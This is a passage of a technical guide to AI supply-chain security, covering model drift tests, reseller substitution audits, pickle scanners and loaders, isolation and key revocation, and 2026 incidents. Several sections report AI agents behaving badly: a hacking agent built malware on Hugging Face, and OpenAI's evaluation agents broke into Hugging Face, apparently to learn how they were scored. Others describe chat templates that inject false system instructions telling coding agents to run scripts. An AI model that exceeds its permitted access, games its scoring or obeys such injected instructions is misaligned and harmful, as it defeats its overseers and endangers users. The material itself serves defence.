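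Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version dated 21 October 2026, and Google deprecated it in July. A test that expects identical text will therefore raise constant false alarms, so users need to compare many answers instead.

### Testing for changes

The best-known study of change in a hosted model is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and reported a fall in accuracy on prime numbers. Critics, notably Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that the study had measured changed behaviour, not lost capability. On the programming questions, for instance, the June version often wrapped its code in formatting marks, and the study counted that code as failing because it did not run as it stood. Chen and his colleagues themselves attributed part of the fall on prime numbers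 to the later model's weaker response to instructions to reason step by step. A customer's application breaks either way, but the customer can fix a change in behaviour by changing the prompt or removing the marks.

A fixed regression test would catch that kind of failure. The company collects perhaps 200 real questions with known answers, puts them to the model every day, and checks whether each response is correct, cites the right document, and has the format the next program expects. It should keep the questions and the scoring program on its own machines. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation service for closure on 30 November 2026, so customers who kept their tests there had to move them.

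Such a test is good at finding large or specific failures but bad at finding rare ones. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, the chance that 200 questions all miss it is 0.992²⁰⁰, or about 20%. On average, fewer than two questions would reach a faulty server, and the model might still answer those correctly. At the worst hour's rate of 16%, about 32 questions would reach one.

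Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a method that needs no correct answers. It tests whether two sets of outputs come from the same distribution. The user sends the same prompts to a trusted reference, P, and to the API, Q, and collects several answers to each. The similarity of two answers, k, is the number of positions at which they have the same token. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the test statistic is

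MMD = average k(p, p′) + average k(q, q′) − 2 × average k(p, q)

where p and p′ are different answers from the reference, q and q′ are different answers from the API, and the averages cover pairs of answers to the same prompt. (MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy.) In words, it measures how much more the answers resemble others from their own source than those from the other source. If pairs from the same source match at 20 positions on average, and mixed pairs at only 15, the result is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. If the sources are identical, it should be close to zero.

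To check whether 10 is more than chance would produce, the user can pool all the answers, split them randomly into two groups and recalculate the result, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a result as large as the real one, the user can conclude under this test that the sources differ.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, each the opening of a Wikipedia article, and collected ten answers of up to 50 tokens for each. The test's power, or chance of detecting a real difference, had a median of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer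 code and the test prompts were not. It also distinguished every pair of different models, though its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

Researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one model offered by one provider) that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test would wrongly flag only one or two of 31 endpoints that all served the published weights, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. Some endpoints' outputs differed from those of Meta's weights more than a completely different model's would have.

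Meta publishes Llama's weights, so a trusted reference was available. The company has no such reference for its language model and must use the model's earlier outputs instead. It should save a few hundred answers when it adopts a snapshot, because it can't collect them later. Running the test every week at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms a year, so the company should test a second sample before acting on a positive result. The test also can't distinguish an improvement from a fault.

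A negative result deserves even more caution. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the same test had less than 20% power against quantized versions of smaller models, and usually about 5%, which is no better than chance. It also found large distances between copies of one model at a reputable provider. The test's power depends heavily on the prompts, model and sample size, and a user can measure it only by trying the test on a known difference, such as two neighbouring snapshots.

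### Resellers that supply a different model

When a model's maker hosts it, the main worry is accidental change. A reseller also has a financial motive to swap models, since it can charge for an expensive one and run a cheap one.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting how they get it. They found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested eight models at each of three popular services with LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that sends a set of questions and matches the answers to those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) appeared to be running a model other than the one advertised. One service's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and two services' GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B.

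When Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of those serving the advertised model and missed 5% of substitutions. Errors by the tool may therefore explain some of the 11 mismatches, but probably not all of them. In four of the 11, the tool identified a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, and a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to make that substitution. The three services were also selected for their popularity and range of models, so the percentage does not represent resellers in general, and it is even less applicable to gateways that disclose where they send requests.

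On MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers, yet LLMmap identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The resellers may have been using different settings or cutting answers short, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Different models can also score similarly on one test. Qwen2.5-7B came within two percentage points of GPT-4o-mini on a difficult science test but scored only 3% on competition mathematics, compared with 14% for GPT-4o-mini. A company that buys through a reseller therefore needs to check both the model's identity and its performance on the company's own task.

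Newer audits are cheaper and look for subtler substitutions. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller with the official API by testing the limits of each model's knowledge. Its test detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With only 16 such comparisons, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17% (95% confidence limit).

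A reseller can make detection harder by replacing only some of the answers. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) presents a test that estimates the share of answers replaced and picks the most likely substitute model from a list of candidates, though the true substitute may not be on the list.

Honest providers complicate matters because they use different settings, which also change the text. *API-TAIL* (2026) deals with this by scoring how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it:

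score = (surprisal of the answer − average surprisal of the model's own answers) ÷ standard deviation

where surprisal is higher for less probable text. A different setting shifts the scores of all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that remain unusual at every temperature. The test counts the answers that stay above 3 and compares the count with what honest settings produce. Other methods, once adjusted to accept the same honest settings, could not detect 10% substitution in 200 requests. But the auditor needs a copy of the advertised model to calculate the scores, so customers can use this method only for models with published weights.

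Dishonest resellers can adapt to evade detection. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites an attack called GhostPrint, which fine-tunes a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint. A reseller might also recognise an auditor's questions and send only those to the real model. Auditors can make this harder by using prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, but the surest protection is to buy from the model's maker or from a provider with a documented supply route.

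### What hardware attestation would add

All these tests infer a model's identity from its behaviour. Hardware attestation of inference (the running of a trained model) would let a customer check it more directly. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* also evaluates this approach. A check would go roughly as follows:

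1. The server loads the model and its software into the protected area, and the processor computes their hashes.
2. The customer's program sends a random number, so that the server can't reuse an old reply.
3. The processor signs the hashes and the random number with a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
4. The customer's program checks the signature, compares the hashes with the expected ones, and sends its prompts over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

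A supplier could keep its weights secret and still publish their hash. The document assistant could then refuse to send a question if the hash had changed, just as its servers refuse an altered embedding model. A reseller that swapped in a cheaper model would fail the check, even if that model's answers closely matched the original's.

As with attested training, the customer would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. The check would cover only what ran inside the protected area, so a router or safety classifier outside it could still change without warning. With the compiler bug of August 2025, customers could have learned from attestation that the sampling software had changed on a particular day, but not that the new version was faulty. Suppliers also update their serving software often, so customers would need to know which new hashes to accept. Attestation would be most useful for checking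 resellers, but they have the least reason to offer it.

### Moving to a new model before the old one retires

Sooner or later the supplier will retire the snapshot, and the company will have to change models deliberately. Suppose that the document assistant uses Claude Opus 4.5. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire this model on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later, and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement. The company could use the time like this:

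| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 23 November | Anthropic announces the retirement |
| By 27 November | An engineer finds every program that still calls Opus 4.5 |
| By 4 December | Developers adapt a test copy of the assistant to Opus 5.5 and run the regression tests |
| 7–18 December | Both models answer the same real questions, but employees see only the old model's answers |
| 4 January | 5% of employees switch to the new model |
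| 11 January | Half of them switch |
| 13 January | Everyone switches, and the old configuration stays ready for use |
| 22 January | Requests to Opus 4.5 begin to fail |

Anthropic emails customers about upcoming retirements of models they use on its own API, but the email may go to someone who no longer works for the customer. The customer can find the affected programs by exporting its usage record, which lists requests by model and access key. OpenAI's API can return a model's shutdown date, so a program could check every model in use each morning and alert an engineer when a date appears.

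Changing the model name in the code may not be enough. If the assistant sets the temperature to zero, Opus 5.5 will reject the request. Prompts tuned to the old model may also need adjusting. Developers should fix these problems before comparing quality, so they don't mistake a formatting fault for a worse model.

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before they switch. Suppose that the company does this with 200 questions:

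| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 168 | 15 |
| **Old model wrong** | 7 | 10 |

The old model scores 91.5% and the new one 87.5%. Only the 22 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong can show which is better, and the old model got 15 of these right and the new one 7. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 13% of the time, so the drop could easily be chance. The developers will probably learn more from reading the 15 new failures than from comparing the percentages. If 12 of them involve tables in old contracts, the developers have found a specific weakness that a better prompt may correct.

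The gradual switch catches problems that the test questions missed. Assigning each employee to one model works better than dividing the questions at random, because employees then notice a consistent change and can describe it. The company should decide beforehand what would make it return everyone to the old model, such as a doubling of complaints or of answers that the next program cannot read.

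A company can return to the old model only until 22 January. In the timetable above, the new model handles all requests for nine days while the old one is still available. A company that waits until the last week to switch will discover problems when it can no longer switch back. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Otherwise, the company must repair its prompts under pressure or move to another model it has already tested.

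## Scanning, safe loading and isolation: limiting harm from a bad component

Unlike the hosted language model, the document assistant's embedding model and packages run on the company's own computers, so a malicious one can read any file and use any key available to the assistant. Signatures, pins and waiting periods make the company less likely to install such a component. The company can also scan what it downloads, load models in ways that keep hidden code from running, and limit what each part of the assistant can reach in case a bad component gets through.

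### Why loading a model can run code

While a program is using a model, the model exists as a collection of Python objects in the computer's memory. Pickle saves these objects as a list of instructions for rebuilding them, and Python follows the instructions when it loads the file. For one block of weights, they amount to this:

1. Import the function that builds a tensor (a grid of numbers).
2. Read the numbers and the dimensions of the grid.
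3. Call the function with these values and keep the result.

A pickle file can import almost any function on the computer, including one that runs operating-system commands. If an attacker has chosen such a function, the command runs while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model, and it has all the permissions of the program that loaded the file.

A safetensors file holds a table of the tensors' names, dimensions and positions, followed by the numbers themselves. It contains no instructions. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, and the code that calculates with them normally comes from a library already on the computer. GGUF files also hold data instead of instructions.

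Most new models are now published without pickle files. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Pickle is much more common among older models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found it in 44.9% of repositories of any age that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Many of these repositories also offered a safetensors copy, but publishers often keep the pickle file for older software, and a program may still load it.

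### What scanners flag and what they miss

A scanner reads the pickle instructions without running them and checks which functions they import. Some scanners use a denylist and flag functions known to be dangerous. Others use an allowlist and flag everything not known to be safe. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded models, uses both.

A function's name is weak evidence of danger, because the same function can be harmless in one file and dangerous in another. Python's "getattr" fetches a named part of an object. YOLO image-recognition models use it for ordinary rebuilding, but attackers can use it to reach something harmful. PickleScan wrongly flagged about a quarter (177) of the 706 benign models that Qin and colleagues checked by hand. The rate was still 23% without the 21 models they had included because Hugging Face had already labelled them unsafe.

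False alarms on this scale make a scanner hard to use, because malicious models are rare. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, examined 145,000 models uploaded to three sites in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, about three in every 10,000. For every 10,000 models, a scanner that caught all three and wrongly flagged a quarter of the rest would raise about 2,500 alarms. Even if malicious files were ten times as common among pickle models, about 99% of the alarms would be false, and engineers would soon stop investigating them.

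Scanners also miss attacks, for several reasons:

- **Incomplete lists.** Ordinary Python libraries contain many functions that can do the same damage as the well-known dangerous ones, and no denylist covers them all.
- **Different routes into the file.** Models often come inside archives. If the scanner unpacks an archive differently from the machine-learning library, it may never see the part that the library loads.
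- **Dependence on earlier steps.** An instruction that looks harmless alone may do something else after an earlier instruction has changed the program's settings.

The second weakness is a common-cause failure. Qin and colleagues tested three widely used scanners, ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling, on seven test files from earlier research that exploit it. None of the scanners could scan any of the files, so running all three would have protected a company from these files no better than running one.

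Their own scanner, DITTO, uses the machine-learning library to find the pickle instructions, records what they would do without running them, and uses a language model to judge whether the result looks like ordinary rebuilding of a saved object. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 benign ones. This is a large improvement on the older tools, although the same team built the benchmark and the results depend on the language model. With one substitute model, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, mostly harmless demonstrations of an attack, and with another it made no mistakes. DITTO was also slower, taking about four seconds per file, compared with a fifth of a second for the older tools.

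Ali and Case's ModelShield runs each model in a separate process and monitors its requests to the operating system, such as opening files or network connections. It traces each request to the step that caused it, so that the library's normal activity does not trigger an alert. Testing the median model took 12.3 seconds. One of the 41 malicious models would have given an attacker remote control of the user's computer. It had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times when ModelShield found it. But this method detects only what happens during the test, so it could miss code that runs only on a particular input or date.

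### When a scanner gives no answer

A scanner can also fail to finish. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling on artificial pickle and PyTorch files, which they grouped into families so that renamed copies would not count twice. They knew whether the files were malicious in 135 of the families. ModelScan reached a decision on 67 of these, or 49.6%:

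| | Correct decision | Wrong decision | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **70 malicious families** | 22 | 0 | 48 |
| **65 benign families** | 45 | 0 | 20 |

The usual accuracy measures leave out the last column. Recall, the share of malicious files that a scanner catches, is 22 ÷ 22 = 100% if only completed scans count, but 22 ÷ 70 = 31% over all the malicious families. A company that treated "no result" as "nothing found" would let in 48 of the 70.

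ModelAudit alone flagged all 70 malicious families in this test, so adding other scanners brought no new detections. A second scanner did help when ModelScan failed, as ModelAudit and Fickling each flagged all 48 malicious families that ModelScan had left undecided. But ModelAudit also flagged 60 of the 65 benign families, including all 20 that ModelScan had left undecided, so on the undecided families it did no better than a program that flags every file.

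The files were artificial, so the 49.6% does not predict how often ModelScan fails on real models. On the 1,051 mostly real files in Qin and colleagues' benchmark, it completed 79%. Still, the existing scanners show a consistent trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms:

| Scanner | Share of Ali and Case's 41 malicious models caught | Share of benign models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
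| ModelScan | 29% | 4% |
| PickleScan | 56% | 25% |
| Fickling | 80% | Over 99% |
| ModelAudit | 93% | 92% |

The right-hand column counts only completed scans. Its first three figures come from Qin and colleagues' 706 models, and the last comes from the artificial files. The middle column covers only malicious models that ModelShield had found, so all four scanners might do worse against attacks that ModelShield cannot detect.

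A sensible rule is to run a second scanner on any file whose first scan does not finish, and to refuse the file if the second scan is also inconclusive. A company that accepts only data formats will rarely need this rule.

### Restricted loaders and conversion

A restricted loader follows the pickle instructions but stops if they call for a function outside its allowlist. PyTorch has had one for years and has used it by default since version 2.6. The loader checks the instructions as it loads the file, which avoids the problem of a scanner and a library reading different parts of the file.

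PyTorch's safe loader also refuses some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% had at least one model that the loader would refuse. Some libraries therefore turn this protection off. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so for its own models, one of which has been downloaded more than a million times. Flair's users then have to rely on scanners.

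PickleBall, a loader by Kellas and colleagues, makes an allowlist for each library by analysing the library's source code to find out which functions its models need. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 201 of 252 benign ones, adding about 2.6% to the loading time. Of the 51 benign models it refused, 36 were YOLO models. False refusals are a security problem because a team whose model is refused will be tempted to switch the loader off. Restricted loaders can also be bypassed. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) report an attack that gets past PyTorch's restricted loader.

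Conversion to safetensors removes the instructions altogether. If the publisher already offers a safetensors file, the company only has to make sure that its software never falls back to the pickle copy. For the embedding model, two more settings in the loading code are enough:

```python
AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "example-org/contract-embedder",
    revision="3f9a1c7e…",
    use_safetensors=True,
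    trust_remote_code=False,
)
```

The first new setting makes loading fail if there is no safetensors file. The second refuses to run Python code from the model's repository.

If the publisher offers only pickle, someone has to load the file once to extract the numbers into a new file. The company should do this on an isolated machine, with a restricted loader if the model allows it. It should then check that both versions produce the same vectors for a set of test passages. It should also record the new file's hash, because the publisher's signature covers only the original.

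| Defence | When it acts | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Before loading | False alarms to investigate | Misses an attack or gives no answer |
| Restricted loader | During loading | Some harmless models will not load | Developers turn it off, or an attacker gets round it |
| Conversion | Once, before use | Someone must load the original safely | Protects only the weights file |

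For a company that can choose its models, safetensors is clearly the best of the three, because it prevents the attack instead of trying to recognise it and usually has no drawbacks. None of the three detects a backdoor that a model learned in training, because the backdoor is in the model's weights.

### Code that comes with the model

A safe weights file may sit in a repository that also contains code. Model designers sometimes publish Python files for calculations that the standard libraries do not support. If a user sets `trust_remote_code` to true, the Transformers library downloads these files and runs them with the user's permissions. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found about 45,000 repositories with such code on five model-sharing sites. Many are legitimate, including that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so a company cannot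 treat the setting as a sign of an attack.

A malicious example appeared on 24 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes an investigation by the security company JFrog. An AI agent built for hacking, whose human operator remains unidentified, uploaded a fake version of a small Llama model. The model's settings file directed the Transformers library to Python code that collected passwords and keys and sent them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own keys.

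The agent had also hidden the code in two pickle files, which PyTorch has blocked by default since version 2.6. The fake model's chat template, a short program that formats conversations, also contained an attack. The Transformers library runs templates in a sandbox that blocks this attack, but some model servers do not. Five hours later, the same account published another model that contained code but no weights. A pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of any victim besides the agent.

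Up-to-date versions of PyTorch and Transformers therefore blocked all these routes unless the user had turned off a protection. People using an older PyTorch or one of those other servers could have been at risk even with default settings. If the company needs a model that requires custom code, a developer should read the Python files and pin the commit they came from, as with any other package.

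### Harmful chat templates in GGUF files

A chat template can also do harm without attacking the software that runs it. The template turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, marking who wrote each message, and can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. A GGUF file contains its template, while a safetensors repository keeps the template in a separate file.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in February that an altered template could plant a backdoor without changing the weights. In November, attackers were using the method. Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on behalf of the security project Malspark and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, as reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

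One account had published two models with Windows spyware attached after the weights, in a part of the file that loading software ignores. The templates were clean at first, but a few days later, on 26 November, the attacker changed them so that the model would begin every answer with a command. The command would start the spyware if a user pasted it into Windows' command-line tool. The other account's three models were aimed at coding agents. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script.

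The data format worked as intended, since loading these files did not trigger the attacks. A person or an agent had to run a command. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert. Safetensors would have stopped the hidden attachment, because its loader rejects files with extra bytes at the end, but it would not have stopped the templates.

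The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The headline's "2400+ Victims" overstates the harm, since one person can download a file several times and many downloaders probably never ran the command. People who downloaded the first account's models before 26 November got the hidden program but not the template text that would start it. Pinning the commit they downloaded would have kept that template out.

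Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. But the German news site KIberblick, in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), reported that one of the files was still available that day from Ollama, another source of downloadable models. KIberblick identified the file by its SHA-256 hash, without downloading the model. A company that learns of a bad model should search its own machines for the hash, because removing a model from a registry does not delete existing copies.

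Templates are easier to check than weights because they are readable text. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* argues that the obstacle is that people do not yet treat them as code that needs a security review. A team can compare a converted model's template with the original publisher's, or set its software to use a reviewed template instead of the one in the file. The document assistant's embedding model has no chat template, but any language model the company runs itself will probably have one.

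### Isolating each part of the assistant

Isolation limits the damage when every check has failed. A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only certain files, network addresses and devices. The company could divide the document assistant into separate processes, each with its own limits:

| Process | Network access | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading a model | Hugging Face, for downloads only | None, if the model is public |
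| Scanning, conversion and test loading | None | None |
| Running the embedding model | Only requests from the assistant's other parts | None |
| Adding documents | Embedding model and database | Database key that can write |
| Finding passages and building the prompt | Embedding model, database and gateway | Database key that can only read |
| Gateway | The language model's supplier | The supplier's API key, with a spending limit |

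A new embedding model would pass through the first three processes in order. The download process fetches the pinned commit, checks the hashes and saves the files. The next process, which has no network connection, scans the files, converts them if necessary, loads the model and runs the test passages. If all these steps succeed, an engineer approves the resulting files and copies them to the server that runs the embedding model. That server can read the files but not change them.

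If the model still contains hidden code, that code can read the questions and passages that the assistant sends to the model, and it can return misleading vectors. But the process holds no keys for it to steal, and it cannot send what it has read to an outside server. The same limits apply to a poisoned package in that process.

The November attack that JFrog investigated shows why both restrictions matter. The code searched the settings of the container it was running in for keys. It also looked for the token that Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, often places inside them automatically. A container offers little protection if the company has put many keys in it. The code then sent what it found to Hugging Face, so a firewall that allowed all traffic to that site would not have stopped the theft. ThreatRoundup advises companies to let model servers download from Hugging Face but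 block them from uploading. The company's embedding server loads an approved local copy of its model, so it doesn't need to do either.

Containers on one machine also share the core of its operating system, and a flaw there can let hostile code escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so it is a better place to load an unfamiliar pickle file for the first time. The company can delete the virtual machine afterwards.

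The gateway benefits least from isolation, because it needs both a valuable key and an internet connection. If the company runs it in a separate process, a poisoned release like LiteLLM's can steal the key for the language model but not the keys to the database. The firewall can also limit the gateway's connections to the supplier's address, which would block most attempts to send a stolen key elsewhere.

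Coding agents need similar limits. The malicious templates that targeted agents worked only if the agent could run commands. Developers should try out downloaded models in a virtual machine that holds no real accounts, and should require the agent to ask before it runs anything.

No published study seems to have measured how much isolation reduces losses from malicious models. Studies of scanners and loaders measure how often these tools recognise or block an attack, and a comparable test of isolation would have to run real attacks against systems with and without it. For now, the case for isolation rests on how the attacks work. The code in the JFrog case had to find a key and send it somewhere, and the arrangement above prevents both in the process that runs the model.

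### Short-lived keys and how to revoke them

A stolen key is useful only until it expires. If a thief copies a key at a random moment in its life, a 90-day key will work for another 45 days on average, and a one-hour token for another 30 minutes. Many cloud services can issue such short-lived tokens automatically to a process that proves its identity, so nobody has to store a permanent key. Some suppliers of hosted models offer only keys that last until someone cancels them. For these, the company can set a low spending limit, replace the key on a fixed schedule and, where the supplier allows it, restrict which network addresses may use the key.

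Short lifetimes do not help while the malicious code is still running, because it can copy each new token as it arrives. The order of the response therefore matters:

1. **Cut off the process.** An engineer disconnects the affected process from the network and keeps a copy of its disk for investigation.
2. **Revoke its keys.** The engineer cancels every key that the process could read, even if there is no evidence of theft.
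3. **Rebuild it.** The team installs the last trusted versions on a clean machine, using the lock file and the recorded model hashes.
4. **Issue new keys.** Only the rebuilt process receives them.
5. **Check the old keys' use.** The team searches the suppliers' logs for requests that the assistant did not make, going back to the day the bad component arrived.

If the team issued new keys before rebuilding the process, the malicious code could steal those too. Once the team revokes the old keys, that part of the assistant stops working until the rebuild is finished, which might take an hour or a day.

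For every key, the company should record which process uses it, who can cancel it, and how to do so at night or when the usual engineer is away. Two processes should never share a key. If the assistant and the payroll system shared one, an engineer responding to a poisoned embedding model couldn't cancel the key without shutting down payroll, and might hesitate while an attacker was still using it.

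## The compromises of 2026: which defences held

Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026, the second time with a key that its developers had meant to cancel months earlier. In May, attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack and Mistral, and in July intruders broke into Hugging Face. These incidents tested the defences against real intruders, and some users escaped harm in ways that others can copy.

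### March: from a security scanner to a stolen credential

The first LiteLLM attack began with the security scanner Trivy. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, on 19 March 2026 a group called TeamPCP took over one of Trivy's service accounts, which software uses for routine jobs. The group published a poisoned version of the scanner and redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action to that version.

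Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in LiteLLM's build for what happened next:

- **No pin.** The build accepted whatever version of Trivy was current, so it could fetch the poisoned one.
- **A shared environment.** Tests, scans and publishing all ran in the same place, so the scanner could read secrets that only the publishing step needed.
- **Permanent credentials.** Those secrets included long-lived credentials for PyPI and for the registries that hold LiteLLM's container images.

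Pinning the build or running the scanner in a separate environment would probably have stopped the attack. A pinned build would not have run the poisoned scanner, and a scanner in a separate environment would have had nothing useful to steal.

On 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI and, soon afterwards, 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM, they bypassed the official build, and the source code on GitHub stayed clean. Version 1.82.7 hid its malicious code in the gateway program. Version 1.82.8 also added a small file that Python runs whenever it starts, even for programs that don't use LiteLLM. The malware collected passwords, cloud keys and Kubernetes tokens and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, an address that LiteLLM does not own.

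A mistake by the attackers led to the quick discovery of the LiteLLM malware in March. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware started a new Python process, which ran the malware again, and so on. Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, traced the problem to LiteLLM after his computer ran out of memory. A more careful attacker would have avoided this mistake, so the quick discovery is weak evidence that people will find the next attack as fast.

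Pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official container image, and LangWatch's *a note on the litellm vulnerability* credits lock files with keeping the poisoned release out of LangWatch's products. Users of LiteLLM's hosted service were also unaffected.

Users of the container image were partly lucky, though, because the exposed secrets included the credentials for publishing images. The attackers could probably have replaced the image as well as the package, and a fixed list of packages inside the original image does not protect anyone who downloads a replacement.

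The Trivy compromise also led to malicious releases of another Python package, telnyx. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police have since charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP.

### How long the March packages were available

Accounts of the March attack disagree about both its length and its reach:

| Source | Time available on PyPI | Downloads |
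|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | No figure |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | About 47,000 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

The last row comes from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). People install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or roughly 1,700 times a minute. The 119,000 downloads over 152 minutes average about 780 a minute, or 46% of the usual rate, which is consistent with PyPI's conclusion that 40–50% of installations were unpinned. If the same downloads had all happened in 46 minutes, the rate would have been about 2,600 a minute, well above normal. FutureSearch's lower count is also plausible for its shorter period, so the arithmetic doesn't show which account is right. However, PyPI's estimate deserves the most weight because PyPI runs the registry.

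LiteLLM gave two different periods for searching old records for the poisoned versions. It told users to check installations made between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, by which time PyPI had deleted the packages, but the search script on the same page covers 08:00 to 12:44. It is safer to search from 08:00 to 16:00, which covers both periods.

Download counts are also a poor measure of the number of victims. An automated build may download the same package hundreds of times a day, while a single download onto a server that stores many keys can harm a whole organisation. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in August that malicious LiteLLM releases may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations. This figure is more useful, but it counts possible exposure and does not show how many organisations lost anything.

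### May: malicious TanStack packages with valid build records

TanStack is a family of popular JavaScript packages for building web applications. In May 2026, attackers hijacked its own release pipeline and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The malicious versions came with valid SLSA build records.

The project's real pipeline had built the packages, so their build records were accurate, and even a strict policy that named the right repository and workflow would have accepted them. But in March the attackers uploaded LiteLLM's files from outside the official build, so a user who required a build record would have rejected them.

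Six minutes is also too short for people to intervene, but projects that kept their existing lock files would have stayed on the older TanStack versions. A cooldown would have protected projects that were updating, as long as the registry removed the malicious versions before the wait ended. Grafana, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, was one of the downstream victims.

Mistral, a French AI company, publishes a Python package for calling its models. LiteLLM reports that version 2.4.6 of this package was one of two PyPI packages poisoned in a coordinated attack that the security company Aikido discovered on 11 May. The same attack hit more than 170 npm packages. The malicious code in Mistral's package ran as soon as a program imported the package.

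LiteLLM passes requests to Mistral's models, but it was unaffected by this attack because its developers write the web requests themselves instead of using Mistral's package. The document assistant's developers could do the same for a supplier with a simple interface, which would remove the supplier's package and its dependencies. They would then have to update their own code whenever the interface changed, so this makes sense for a few basic requests but not for a large set of features.

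### July: the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked, which gives no particular reason to suspect that they altered models. But anyone with enough access to a registry could replace a file that thousands of people download, so users need a way to check their own copies.

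If the company recorded the hash of its embedding model before July, it can download the same commit again and compare the new hash with the recorded one, without relying on anything Hugging Face displays.

A company that first downloaded the model after July has no earlier hash of its own, so it needs a reference that an intruder at Hugging Face could not have edited. This could be a signature made with a key that the publisher keeps elsewhere, or a hash that another user recorded before the break-in. Signed models seem to be rare on Hugging Face, so old copies and old hashes are usually the best evidence, and both are worth keeping.

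### October: from a leaked key to a signed release

The second attack on LiteLLM took nearly five months to develop. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, published the project's own analysis two days after the malicious release. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) adds most of the exact times:

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
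|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally publishes the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. It removes the file but does not revoke the key |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to enter the system and takes a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation |
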